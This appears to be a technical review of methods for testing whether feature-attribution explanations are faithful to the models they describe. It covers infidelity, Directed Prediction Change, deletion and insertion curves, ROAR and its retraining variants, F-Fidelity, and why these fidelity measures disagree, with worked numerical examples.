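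*FRInGe* (2026), a paper on a new version of integrated gradients, estimates infidelity from 50 perturbations per image. That may be enough for an average over many images, because independent sampling errors shrink when averaged. It is less likely to be enough to tell which of two explanations of a single image is better. Faithfulness correlation has the same problem, and Bhatt and colleagues warn that their sample of groups may give an inaccurate estimate. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) provides estimators with known rates of convergence, so a researcher can work out in advance how many samples to draw.

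Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025), in *The Directed Prediction Change*, measured how noisy infidelity is. They drew 640 perturbations for each of a set of skin-lesion images, then repeatedly took random subsets of 20 to 640 and recomputed the infidelity of several explanation methods. The ranges of one standard deviation around the averages overlapped heavily, so they found it hard to tell the methods apart without a large number of runs. The true spread is probably wider, since the larger subsets shared many of their perturbations. However, these ranges describe each method separately, and a comparison based on the differences between methods could be more precise.

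### A test without random sampling

Iselborn and colleagues propose Directed Prediction Change (DPC), a measure that involves no random draws. It adapts the deletion curve, a common test that resets features to the baseline in order of their attribution scores and records how the model's score changes.

The original test works for attributions that measure contributions relative to a baseline, but not for gradients. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model of future capital, 1.05 × (investment 1) + 10 × (investment 2), for someone who has put 100,000 into the first and 1,000 into the second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds more capital in the second investment. The contributions relative to a baseline of zero are 105,000 and 10,000, so the first investment accounts for most of the capital. Both attributions are correct, but they rank the investments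 in opposite orders.

A gradient can also appear to have the wrong sign. Suppose a lender's approval score rises by 2 for every unit of income, so the gradient is 2, and an applicant's income is one unit below average. Resetting income to the average raises the score by 2, as the gradient predicts. The original test counts this as a mistake because removing a feature with a positive attribution is supposed to lower the score.

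DPC corrects for this by taking the direction of the change into account:

$$\text{DPC}_t = \operatorname{sign}(\phi_i)\cdot\operatorname{sign}(\Delta x_i)\cdot\Delta f_t$$

Here Δxᵢ is the change in the feature at step t and Δf is the resulting change in the model score. The product is positive whenever the score moves in the direction the attribution predicts. In the income example, the product is 2. The procedure runs once from the most important feature to the least and once in reverse. The final result is a weighted area between the two curves, and it is the same each time the procedure is repeated.

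Iselborn and colleagues tested DPC on 4,744 configurations of seven explanation methods, using skin-lesion images and credit records, with a linear model and a neural network for each. The linear models provide a useful check because the gradient perfectly describes their response to changes. The gradient scored only slightly above random numbers on the original test, but well above the other methods on DPC.

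DPC needed 40 runs of the model per explanation, compared with 640 for infidelity. On the skin-lesion images, an evaluation took 594 seconds on average with DPC and 4,925 with infidelity, a speedup of 8.3 times, or 9.9 by the medians. Most of the speedup is due to infidelity being run with 640 perturbations. If infidelity used 50, as in *FRInGe*, DPC would save only a fifth of the runs.

Iselborn and colleagues also conclude that DPC measures the same property as infidelity under small perturbations, but the evidence for this is mixed. Low infidelity and high DPC are both good, so the two measures should correlate negatively if they agree. Across methods other than LIME, the rank correlation was between −0.42 and −0.71 for the four models. Across different settings of LIME on the credit data, it was −0.83 with the linear model but +0.70 with the neural network, where settings that did well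 on one measure tended to do badly on the other. Iselborn and colleagues suspect that this was due to outliers and to many infidelity scores being almost identical, which makes their order sensitive to noise. But noise alone would pull the correlation towards 0, so it doesn't explain a value of +0.70.

Judging by their formulas, DPC and infidelity should sometimes disagree. DPC uses the order and signs of the attributions but not their sizes, so doubling every attribution does not change DPC. Infidelity measures whether the attributions add up to the change in the model's score, which DPC cannot test.

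Removing the randomness doesn't remove other errors. An image has far more than 20 pixels, so each of the 20 steps replaces many pixels at once, and DPC sums their attributions and changes before taking the signs. Iselborn and colleagues acknowledge that opposite changes can cancel out within a step, and that DPC is less accurate for images than for tables.

### Importance and direction inside a language model

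Researchers can also test attributions for features inside a model. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They tested SHAP, a family of methods that compute or approximate Shapley values, on GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that translates a model's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

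They first trained two small classifiers, called probes, to tell from these features whether a film review was positive. One probe was linear and the other was a neural network. They then used SHAP to score each feature's contribution to the probe's output, averaged over 2,000 reviews. Finally, they increased 116 of the features one at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how much this raised the model's preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful".

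Two correlations show how well the scores predict the measured effects. The importance correlation ignores signs and measures whether features with larger scores have larger effects. The direction correlation keeps the signs and measures whether features with positive scores push the model towards "wonderful" and those with negative scores towards "awful". Suppose three features have scores of 3, −2 and 1 and effects of −3, 2 and −1. The importance correlation is 1, but the direction correlation is −1 because each effect is the negative of its score.

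| Scores | Importance correlation | Direction correlation |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| SHAP, neural probe | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Integrated gradients, neural probe | 0.28 | −0.05 |

The three importance correlations of 0.26 to 0.28 and the direction correlation of 0.41 were statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The importance correlations are still weak, since a correlation of 0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the ranks. When Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the experiment with ten random samples of 20 features, no individual result was significant after the correction.

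SHAP's failure to predict direction may have more to do with averaging than with the method. For a linear probe, a feature's average SHAP score is its weight multiplied by the difference between its average activity in the 2,000 reviews and in 100 reference reviews. Both sets come from the same collection, so this difference and its sign are largely due to chance. Multiplying the weights by these differences can easily destroy the information about direction in the weights.

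Scores for individual sentences did slightly better. When only the active features in each of 100 sentences were switched off, one at a time, the direction correlation averaged 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural probe. The averaged scores had correlations of −0.31 and −0.44 on the same features.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew which features had changed. When they added a short clause with a sentiment word to a neutral sentence, a changed feature outranked an unchanged one 79% of the time. When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, the rate fell to 52%, barely better than chance. They suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, each of which changes too little to stand out.

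The low correlations don't prove that SHAP misdescribed the probes. SHAP's values are exact for the linear probe. But the scores explain a probe, while the effects come from GPT-2, and the probe may use a feature that has little influence on which word GPT-2 prefers. The experiment therefore tests both whether SHAP describes the probe and whether the probe is a good stand-in for the language model.

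Agreement between explanation methods does not show that they are faithful to the model. For the neural probe, SHAP and integrated gradients had a rank correlation of 0.62 with each other, more than twice the correlation of either with the measured effects.

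## Testing explanations by removing features

Many tests of an attribution use only the order of its scores, not their sizes. If the order is right, the model's output score should fall quickly when we remove the top-ranked features first, and recover quickly when we restore them first. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) call these tests deletion and insertion.

1. Rank the features from the highest attribution to the lowest.
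2. For deletion, start from the real input and reset the features to the baseline in that order. For insertion, start from the baseline and restore the features in that order.
3. Run the model after each step and record its score.
4. Average the recorded scores to get the area under the curve.

If S_k contains the k top-ranked features out of d, the two areas are

$$\text{deletion} = \frac{1}{d+1}\sum_{k=0}^{d} f(x_{S_k\leftarrow\text{baseline}}), \qquad \text{insertion} = \frac{1}{d+1}\sum_{k=0}^{d} f(x_{N\setminus S_k\leftarrow\text{baseline}})$$

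A good explanation has a low deletion area and a high insertion area. An older summary, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), averages the falls in the score instead of the scores themselves:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\bigl(f(x) - f(x_{S_k\leftarrow\text{baseline}})\bigr)$$

Here L is the number of removal steps, and higher AOPC values are better. When the test removes every feature, AOPC is f(x) minus the deletion area. AOPC depends on the model's initial confidence, since a probability of 0.4 cannot fall by more than 0.4. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues point out in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* that some researchers therefore rescale it.

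In the small model f = 2a + b + ac, with every feature at 1 and a baseline of 0, four of the six possible rankings give these results.

| Ranking | Scores during deletion | Deletion area | AOPC | Scores during insertion | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 4, 1, 0, 0 | 1.25 | 2.75 | 0, 2, 3, 4 | 2.25 |
| a, c, b | 4, 1, 1, 0 | 1.50 | 2.50 | 0, 2, 3, 4 | 2.25 |
| b, a, c | 4, 3, 0, 0 | 1.75 | 2.25 | 0, 1, 3, 4 | 2.00 |
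| c, b, a | 4, 3, 2, 0 | 2.25 | 1.75 | 0, 0, 1, 4 | 1.25 |

The Shapley values, (2.5, 1, 0.5), rank the features in the order a, b, c and get the best result on every measure. Scores of (100, 1, 0.5) would do equally well because they give the same ranking, but infidelity would penalise them heavily. The leave-one-out values, (3, 1, 1), tie b with c, so their deletion area is 1.25 or 1.50 depending on how the software breaks the tie.

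Insertion for one ranking uses the same inputs as deletion for the reverse ranking, so 2.25 and 1.25 each appear in both columns. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) defines deletion so that the least important features are removed first. The insertion and deletion curves then use the same inputs, and with a single baseline the area under one is almost exactly 1 minus the area under the other. Deletion as defined by Petsiuk and colleagues gives information that insertion doesn't, as the first two rows show.

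Møller and colleagues also train a network to produce rankings with the largest possible insertion area. This makes sense if fidelity is defined as a good curve. However, Cai and colleagues cite earlier work which objects that searching for the biggest change in the output can produce a removal order that exploits the model's weaknesses without describing how it normally works. A good curve is also weaker evidence for a method that was trained on the curve, so the other measures that Møller and colleagues report are important.

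### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Some explanations are just a short list of features, with no ranking inside the list. Sarpong and Commey describe two measures that suit this case, which DeYoung and colleagues made standard for language models. For a list S,

$$\text{comprehensiveness}(S) = f(x) - f(x_{S\leftarrow\text{baseline}}), \qquad \text{sufficiency}(S) = f(x) - f(x_{N\setminus S\leftarrow\text{baseline}})$$

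Comprehensiveness is how much the model's score falls when we remove the features listed in the explanation, so a higher value is better. Sufficiency is how much the score falls when we keep only those features, so a lower value is better, despite the name.

In the small model, the lists {a, b} and {a, c} tie on sufficiency because keeping either pair gives a score of 3, which is 1 below the full score. But removing {a, b} lowers the score by 4, since c adds nothing without a, while removing {a, c} lowers it by only 3, because b still contributes 1.

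A refusal letter needs a comprehensive list of reasons if the applicant reads it as advice on improving the score, and a sufficient list if the applicant reads it as grounds that were enough for a refusal. However, the sufficiency measure only checks whether the listed features are enough when everything else in the file is at its baseline.

Longer lists have an advantage on both measures. The list {a, b, c} has a comprehensiveness of 4 and a sufficiency of 0, although it doesn't show which features matter. Only lists of the same length can therefore be compared fairly.

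### Removal creates inputs the model has never seen

Suppose a lender's model was trained on real credit files, and a test sets the number of open accounts to zero while the file still shows a balance of 20,000. No real applicant has such a file, so the training data included none like it. If the score changes sharply, the reason may be that the number of accounts matters to the score, or it may be that the file is impossible.

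The same problem affects images with blank patches and texts with gaps. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, with a constant colour. Their classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. Since removing random pixels can reduce accuracy this much, a steep fall is poor evidence that an explanation identified the pixels the classifier relies on.

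A partial remedy is to compare masking in the explanation's order with masking in random order. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) did this for 30 series of sales figures. Masking positions in order of attribution damaged the forecasts much faster than masking them in random order. The average gap between the two was 0.217 for deletion and 0.271 for insertion, and both gaps stayed significant across five redraws of the random background data. Both orders mask the same number of positions, so the amount of masking cannot explain the difference. The arrangement of the masked positions still could, if masking by attribution tends to remove long unbroken stretches while random masking leaves scattered holes.

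The choice of baseline affects how strange the inputs look. Petsiuk and colleagues noticed that when insertion reveals an oval region on a plain background, a classifier may label it a balloon. They therefore start insertion from a blurred copy of the image, which has no sharp edges. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. These reasons are sensible, but the choice also favours large effects. Blurring gave every method a higher insertion score, and they describe the aim of deletion as fooling the classifier quickly.

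The two tests also reward different kinds of explanation. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion begins near the real image and rewards sharply concentrated maps, while insertion begins far from it and rewards maps that spread over more of the object. The paper therefore favours deletion. Its own method scores best on deletion, while Petsiuk and colleagues' method scores best on insertion.

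*Learn to Rank* (2026) averages each measure over black, average-colour and blurred baselines. Averaging makes the result less dependent on one arbitrary choice, but it can hide cases where the baselines give different results. It can also mean testing an explanation against a baseline that the explanation didn't use, the kind of mismatch Cai and colleagues warn about. In the small model, an explanation with a baseline of c = 1 correctly gives c no credit, but a test that resets c to 0 measures a drop of 1 and counts this as an error.

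### Keeping the amount of information equal

Some tests for language models use the attribution scores as probabilities. Soft sufficiency keeps each word with a probability equal to its score, between 0 and 1, and soft comprehensiveness removes each word with that probability. Both are meant to test the whole set of scores without a hard cut-off between important and unimportant words.

The result depends on how far the model's predictions for the next word move. If Δ is the distance between the original predictions and those for the altered text, and Δ₀ is the distance when every word is blank, then

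$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\,\Delta_0 - \Delta_{\text{kept}})}{\Delta_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{removed}}}{\Delta_0}$$

Soft-NS is the sufficiency measure and Soft-NC the comprehensiveness measure. High values are good for both.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this comparison is unfair because a method that assigns higher scores keeps more words. On film reviews, the sufficiency test kept an average of 8 words for one method, 17 to 21 for most others, and 80 for random scores. The random scores came second out of eight methods because they left the model more text, so its predictions changed less.

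Huang and Chan correct this by raising every score to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target π:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

where m is the number of words and sᵢ is the score of word i. For example, two words with scores of 0.64 and 0.16 have an average of 0.4. With α = ½, the scores become 0.8 and 0.4, and the average rises to 0.6. The order stays the same. Every method now keeps the same expected number of words, and the researchers repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95.

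With this correction, random scores had the worst average sufficiency across five datasets for both language models in the main experiment, Llama and Mistral, as they should in a sensible test. The comprehensiveness results are harder to interpret because at least two established methods did worse than random on each model. Grad-ELLM, which Huang and Chan introduce in the same paper, had the best average comprehensiveness on both.

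The corrected test uses a rescaled version of the explanation, so it can no longer show whether the original scores were too high or too low. The altered texts are still unnatural, because the test replaces the numerical representation of each missing word with zeros. Huang and Chan found that the methods beat random scores only when π was above about 0.5. They cannot tell whether this is because the model needs more context or because the explanations rank the top words badly.

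### Retraining the model on altered data

One way to address the model's unfamiliarity with blanked images is to train it on them. Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which was the main method of this kind for years. It computes an explanation for every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. A bigger fall in accuracy is supposed to mean a better explanation.

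With a random 90% of pixels missing, the network's accuracy was 0.5% before retraining and 63.53% after. Most of the original drop therefore came from unfamiliar inputs rather than lost information. Hooker and colleagues then tested 18 methods on three image collections, training five networks for each method and removal level. The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a modified form of the gradient) did no better than a random ranking. Only methods that combined many noisy estimates by squaring them or taking their variance clearly beat the random ranking.

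The main objection to ROAR is that it tests a different model from the one the explanation describes. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative for the original model too.

Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration suggests why this isn't a complete answer. Their dataset had 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and they ranked the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, removing these 12 quickly reduced a linear model's accuracy. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until they started removing the informative features. They conclude that the test without retraining had wrongly rewarded a terrible ranking.

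But the linear model may have relied on the uninformative features. The data are generated by adding a large shared disturbance to all 16 features, and a least-squares model will generally use the uninformative ones to estimate the disturbance and subtract it. Removing them then hurts the original model because it can no longer subtract the disturbance as accurately. The retrained model does well because it finds another way to separate signal from noise. ROAR correctly identifies which features contain information about the label, but fidelity concerns which features the original model uses.

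Retraining also lets information leak through the shape of the missing region. Suppose an explanation perfectly outlines a handwritten 7 and the test blanks out those pixels. The hole is still shaped like a 7, and a new network can learn to recognize it. Accuracy stays high, so the good explanation scores poorly. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) credits the discovery of this problem to ROAD, a later test that fills in the missing pixels and doesn't retrain. The paper's own test generates a new version of the video without the content in question. As a control, it deletes the same amount of content at random.

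*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports another weakness, a persistent bias involving blurriness in both ROAR and ROAD. For example, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that two methods with smooth maps did slightly better under ROAR on small photographs than the paper's own finer-grained method. Smoothing that method's maps closed the gap. The likely reason is that neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so a retrained network can reconstruct scattered missing pixels but not a large missing patch. Blurring an explanation adds no information about the model, so it shouldn't count as an improvement in fidelity.

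### Keeping the top features instead of removing them

Cai and colleagues traced some of ROAR's strange results to negative attributions. ROAR removes the features with the highest scores first, so features with negative scores remain, even though they can be very informative.

The digits 1 and 7 show how this happens. Both have a long stroke, which may count as evidence for a 1, so it gets a negative score in a picture of a 7. ROAR removes the stroke from the 1s, where its score is positive, and leaves it in the 7s. The stroke is then a reliable sign of a 7 in the altered dataset, and a retrained network can use it. Cai and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, removing the highest-scoring features makes such shared features more informative.

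One proposal reverses the test by removing the lowest-scoring features and keeping the highest, so high accuracy is good. KEAR (keep and retrain) fully retrains the network on these images. Another version, KAFT-C, keeps the original network and adjusts only its last layer. With a tenth of the training data and a tenth of the training rounds, it is about 100 times faster. A related test, |RAFT-C|, also adjusts only the last layer but removes the features with the largest scores regardless of sign, so low accuracy is good.

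The extended version of *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) reports accuracies on handwritten digits after removing 90% of the pixels. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image.

| Test | Good result | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR | Low | 78.6% | 88.9% | 89.3% | 97.0% |
| KEAR | High | 78.6% | 94.4% | 97.3% | 99.0% |
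| KAFT-C | High | 32.9% | 59.2% | 74.2% | 96.5% |
| \|RAFT-C\| | Low | 32.9% | 22.1% | 23.1% | 11.4% |

Integrated gradients goes from worst to best even though its scores don't change. Under |RAFT-C|, it leaves the network about as accurate as always guessing the same digit. This is strong evidence that the signs of the scores distort ROAR. The signs may also explain part of the original finding by Hooker and colleagues, since the methods that beat random square their estimates or take their variance, so none of their scores are negative.

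The difference between 97.0% and 99.0% is small because a fully retrained network can recognise almost every digit from either the highest-scoring tenth of the pixels or the lowest-scoring tenth. KAFT-C separates the methods much more clearly because the original network's layers stay fixed and cannot learn to use whatever information is left.

The shape of the mask still leaks information when features are kept instead of removed. If an explanation keeps the outline of a 7, the outline itself reveals the digit, and the leak now makes the explanation look better than it is. Freezing most of the network probably limits the leak, but the experiments don't measure how much of the accuracy comes from the mask's shape.

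The case for the new tests is also partly circular. Cai and colleagues expected integrated gradients to beat SmoothGrad, and SmoothGrad to beat the plain gradient, and they count it in favour of the tests that the results came out in this order. But when integrated gradients failed on SwinT, a large image classifier, they looked for the fault in integrated gradients. With 90% of the pixels removed, it scored 9.9% on KAFT-C, against 8.0% for random removal. On another network, ResNet50, it had scored 24.7% against 13.0%.

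Their diagnosis may well be right. They show images in which integrated gradients gave high scores to uninformative regions, and they offer a plausible mechanism. For the function (x₁ − x₂)², with an input of (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), the method gives both features a score of zero because their effects cancel at every point along the path. Yet resetting either feature alone changes the output from 0 to 1. Adding noise to the path should reduce this cancellation, and a noisy version of integrated gradients did reach 42.9% on SwinT. This result supports their diagnosis, but validating a test requires evidence beyond its agreement with what researchers already believed about the methods.

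### Fine-tuning with random masks

The leak arises because retraining uses masks that come from the explanation. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) avoid it in *F-Fidelity* by using random masks instead. They fine-tune a copy of the model on inputs with up to 10% of their elements removed at random, and the same copy can test every explanation method.

The test itself stays within the range of those masks. It takes the elements that the explanation ranks highest and removes a random half of them, but never more than 10% of the whole input. If β is this limit, n is the number of elements in the input and s is the number in the explanation, the share of the explanation that disappears is

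$$\alpha^+ = \min\Bigl(0.5,\; \frac{\beta n}{s}\Bigr)$$

An explanation that covers half an image loses only a fifth of its pixels at a time. The test repeats this 50 times and records how often the model still gives the correct answer. A bigger fall in accuracy indicates a more faithful explanation. A matching test removes low-ranked elements, and in that test a smaller fall is better.

Zheng and colleagues measured how well the fine-tuning works by removing a random 10% of each input.

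| Task and model | Original: intact | Original: 10% missing | Fine-tuned: intact | Fine-tuned: 10% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, ResNet | 73.2% | 41.8% | 73.1% | 73.0% |
| Photographs, vision transformer | 50.3% | 39.9% | 46.9% | 47.3% |
| Boiler faults, convolutional network | 82.2% | 57.9% | 86.4% | 63.9% |
| Film reviews, recurrent network | 82.5% | 79.8% | 82.7% | 79.2% |

For the ResNet, fine-tuning removed the problem almost completely. The text model barely had the problem before fine-tuning, and Zheng and colleagues recommend simpler removal tests in such cases. On the boiler data, the fine-tuned model still lost more than 20 points. Either the model had still not adapted to random masks, or the missing sensor readings mattered to its predictions.

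To check the test's rankings, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to existing explanations, so that they knew the correct order. Ordinary removal and ROAR ranked the explanations almost backwards when Grad-CAM, a method that produces coarse heat maps, was applied to CIFAR-100 photographs. On a scale where −1 is the correct order and 1 is the exact reverse, the correlation was 0.81 for ordinary removal, 0.99 for ROAR and −0.60 for F-Fidelity. In the three other experiments with a ResNet, F-Fidelity got the order exactly right.

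However, in those three tests, removing a random half of the explanation without fine-tuning also got the order exactly right. Fine-tuning mattered only for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, where partial removal alone scored 0.20. Much of the gain may therefore come from removing less at a time.

Removing less of the input also makes the test less thorough. In the small model, {a, b} scores 4 on comprehensiveness and {a, c} scores 3. If we instead remove one feature at random from each list, the drop is either 3 or 1 for both lists, with an average of 2. The lists tie because the test no longer removes a and c together, so it cannot detect that they share an effect.

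The copy also differs from the original model. In the experiments, heavier masking during fine-tuning made the copy more robust but reduced how often it agreed with the original. At the standard setting, the vision transformer lost three points of accuracy on intact images. Results for the copy apply to the original only to the extent that the two behave alike, so it would help to report how often they agree alongside every F-Fidelity score.

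### Predicting changes the model has learned to handle

A model that has trained on masked inputs from the start needs no copy. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build this into their definition of fidelity. They call an explanation faithful for a given set of changes to the input or to the model's internal state if it meets two conditions:

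- **Agreement:** the scores predict the effect of each change to within a stated tolerance.
- **Validity:** the model has trained on such changes, or its training has explicitly prepared it for them.

If Δℓ is the observed change in the model's score for a word, Δℓ̂ is the change that the explanation predicts, and ξ is the tolerance, agreement means that

$$|\Delta \ell - \hat{\Delta}\ell| \le \xi$$

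Infidelity averages errors over many changes, but this condition limits the error on each one. In the small model, the leave-one-out values satisfy it with ξ = 0 if we remove only one feature at a time, but require ξ = 1 if we can remove any combination. The Shapley values require ξ = 0.5 in both cases. A claim that an explanation agrees with the model is therefore incomplete without both the tolerance ξ and the set of changes.

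Madsen and colleagues apply the definition to Steerling-8B, a language model trained to reconstruct texts in which a random share of the words, from none to all, is masked. Masking a word to test an explanation therefore gives the model the kind of input it was trained on. ROAR achieves this only for a newly trained model and F-Fidelity only for a fine-tuned copy, but Steerling-8B can be tested this way in the form people use.

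Steerling-8B's input attributions are leave-one-out values with the mask as the baseline, so they automatically agree with the effect of masking a single word. Masking groups of words is a more demanding test, because the definition requires a prediction made without running the model on the altered input. The test's validity is also a matter of degree. Training includes random masks of every size, but in a long text the model may never have seen a mask that hides exactly the few words an explanation picked out.

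Training a model on masked text also makes "removing" a word mean masking it, while readers may think of deleting it. If we mask "not" in "the film is not boring", the input still shows that a word is missing, and the model can predict that it was "not" or "very". If we delete "not", the sentence becomes "the film is boring". Both inputs resemble the model's training data, but they can produce very different scores.

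## Why fidelity measures disagree and how they are tested

Fidelity measures often disagree about which of two explanations is better. Some of the measures may be faulty, or they may measure different things. Shanklin and colleagues argue that they mostly measure different things. They break each measure down into three choices:

1. which altered inputs to compare with the original,
2. which responses by the model count in the explanation's favour,
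3. how to combine the results into one number.

In symbols, the fidelity of an explanation e of the output f(x) is

$$\text{fidelity}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{x'\sim\nu_e}\bigl[\ell_e\bigl(f(x), f(x')\bigr)\bigr]$$

where ν is the distribution of altered inputs x′, ℓ is the credit for the model's response to one of them, and 𝒜 combines the credits, usually by averaging. Higher is better, so measures such as infidelity change sign.

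| Measure | Altered inputs | What counts in favour | Combined by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random perturbations | A small squared gap between the forecast and actual change | Average |
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the listed features | A large fall in the score | Single comparison |
| Sufficiency | The input with only the listed features | A small fall in the score | Single comparison |
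| Faithfulness correlation | The input without random groups of features | Larger falls where the forecast is larger | Correlation |

Infidelity tests every explanation on the same kinds of altered input and uses the explanation only to predict how the model's output will change. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use the explanation to decide how to alter the input, so they usually test two explanations on different inputs.

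Shanklin and colleagues rebuilt eight measures in this form. They left out ROAR, which retrains the model, because the form assumes that the model stays fixed.

### How rankings reverse

Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each contradict the other two. Their example is a model with four switches that scores 20 when all are on. Turning off switch 1, 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1 respectively. With only two switches on, the score is 1 for switches 1 and 2, 7 for 2 and 3, 6 for 3 and 4, and 5 for 1 and 4. Infidelity here uses single removals, and the other two measures use the two switches with the highest attributions.

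| Attribution | Top two | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution wins on one measure. The model isn't especially strange, since turning a switch on never lowers the score.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness rank the last two rows differently because they depend on different pairs of switches. The second attribution does better on sufficiency because keeping switches 2 and 3 gives a score of 7, while keeping 3 and 4 gives 6. The third does better on comprehensiveness because removing 3 and 4 leaves 1 and 2, which score only 1, while removing 2 and 3 leaves 1 and 4, which still score 5.

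This kind of reversal can happen only when features affect the model's output jointly. If every feature contributed independently, sufficiency and comprehensiveness would add up to the same total for every list, and a list that did better on one would also do better on the other.

Infidelity can disagree with them even without joint effects, because it depends on the sizes of the attributions. In the model f = 3a + 2b, the attribution (30, 20) ranks the features correctly but is ten times too large, while (2.4, 2.6) is close to the true effects but ranks b first. The second attribution has much lower infidelity, but the first does better on both other measures if we list only the top feature.

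The proof establishes that reversals are possible. It doesn't show how often they occur, because Shanklin and colleagues chose the scores to produce them.

### Rival concepts, open choices or measurement error

Fidelity measures may disagree for three reasons. Researchers may have rival concepts of fidelity, for example if some require an explanation to match the model's internal computation and others require it to match only the model's responses. They may share an incomplete concept and fill in the missing details differently when they design measures. Or the measures may all estimate the same quantity, but with different errors.

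Shanklin and colleagues favour the view that the concept is incomplete. They argue that the measures don't reflect rival concepts, because all eight use the model's scores for the original and altered inputs to evaluate an explanation and so share a standard of accuracy. They also argue against measurement error. Because the three-part form reproduces each measure's rankings exactly, they say, the differences lie in what the measures define and not in how well they estimate it. Their point that a bare list of factors doesn't specify a definite claim also supports their view, and it doesn't depend on the eight measures.

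The argument against rival concepts is partly circular. The three-part form only admits measures that rely on the model's scores, so it would have excluded any measure of how well an explanation matches the model's internal computation from the start. However, Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to measures of the kind they studied.

The argument against measurement error is also incomplete, because a quantity with an exact definition can still be a poor indicator of something else. Body mass index has an exact formula, but doctors use it as a rough guide to body fat. Similarly, a researcher may use comprehensiveness to estimate how much a model relies on certain pixels in ordinary photographs, and the estimate may be wrong because photographs with blank patches disrupt the model's predictions. Shanklin and colleagues accept that some choices, such as the baseline, could count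 either as part of the definition or as a source of error.

Experiments can help separate the two views. If the measures disagree only because they use different definitions of fidelity, each should give consistent results and pass a test of the specific claim it is meant to check, whereas an unreliable measure would fail that test.

### Consistency across images and settings

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed methods that psychologists use to check whether a test gives consistent results. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and used four attribution methods to explain its outputs for 10,000 images. As a control, they added an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without using the classifier.

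They treated each image as a judge that ranks the explanation methods and measured how well the judges agreed, using Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here D_o is the observed disagreement between the rankings and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings are no more alike than random ones. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, for a test that deleted the top-ranked pixels first. It fell to 0.37 without the edge detector. Alpha was never above 0.18 for a measure that correlates attributions with the effects of changing single pixels.

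Low agreement between images means that the method with the best average may not be the best choice for the next image. It doesn't prove that the measure is wrong, since one method may describe the classifier better on some images and worse on others.

A more informative comparison keeps the image and the explanation fixed and changes only one detail of the test. Tomsett and colleagues replaced deleted pixels with the average colour in one version of a test and with random colours in another. The two sets of scores had correlations of 0.57 to 0.77, depending on the explanation method, and the top-ranked method changed. Some of this difference may be legitimate, because changing the replacement colour changes the baseline.

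The edge detector did best when the researchers deleted the lowest-ranked pixels first, a test in which a smaller fall in the classifier's confidence is better. The edge detector gives low scores to large areas of uniform colour, and replacing those areas removes little information. These pixels do matter little, but it can identify them from the picture alone. A good result on this test is therefore not evidence that an explanation contains any information about the model.

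Scores from deleting the highest-ranked pixels and scores from deleting the lowest-ranked pixels also rose and fell together across images, with correlations of 0.11 to 0.77. A large fall in confidence is good on the first test and bad on the second, so a given method tended to do worse on one test for the images where it did better on the other. This is probably because some predictions are fragile and change whichever pixels are deleted. If so, the scores partly measure how fragile a prediction is.

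Tomsett and colleagues used one classifier and one dataset, and they present their results as proof that measures can be inconsistent, not that they always are. In *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to eight datasets and many more measures, and also found that different measures seem to capture different properties.

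*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) points out that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for a good fidelity measure. A measure that always ranked the same explanation method first would agree perfectly across images, even if that method were useless.

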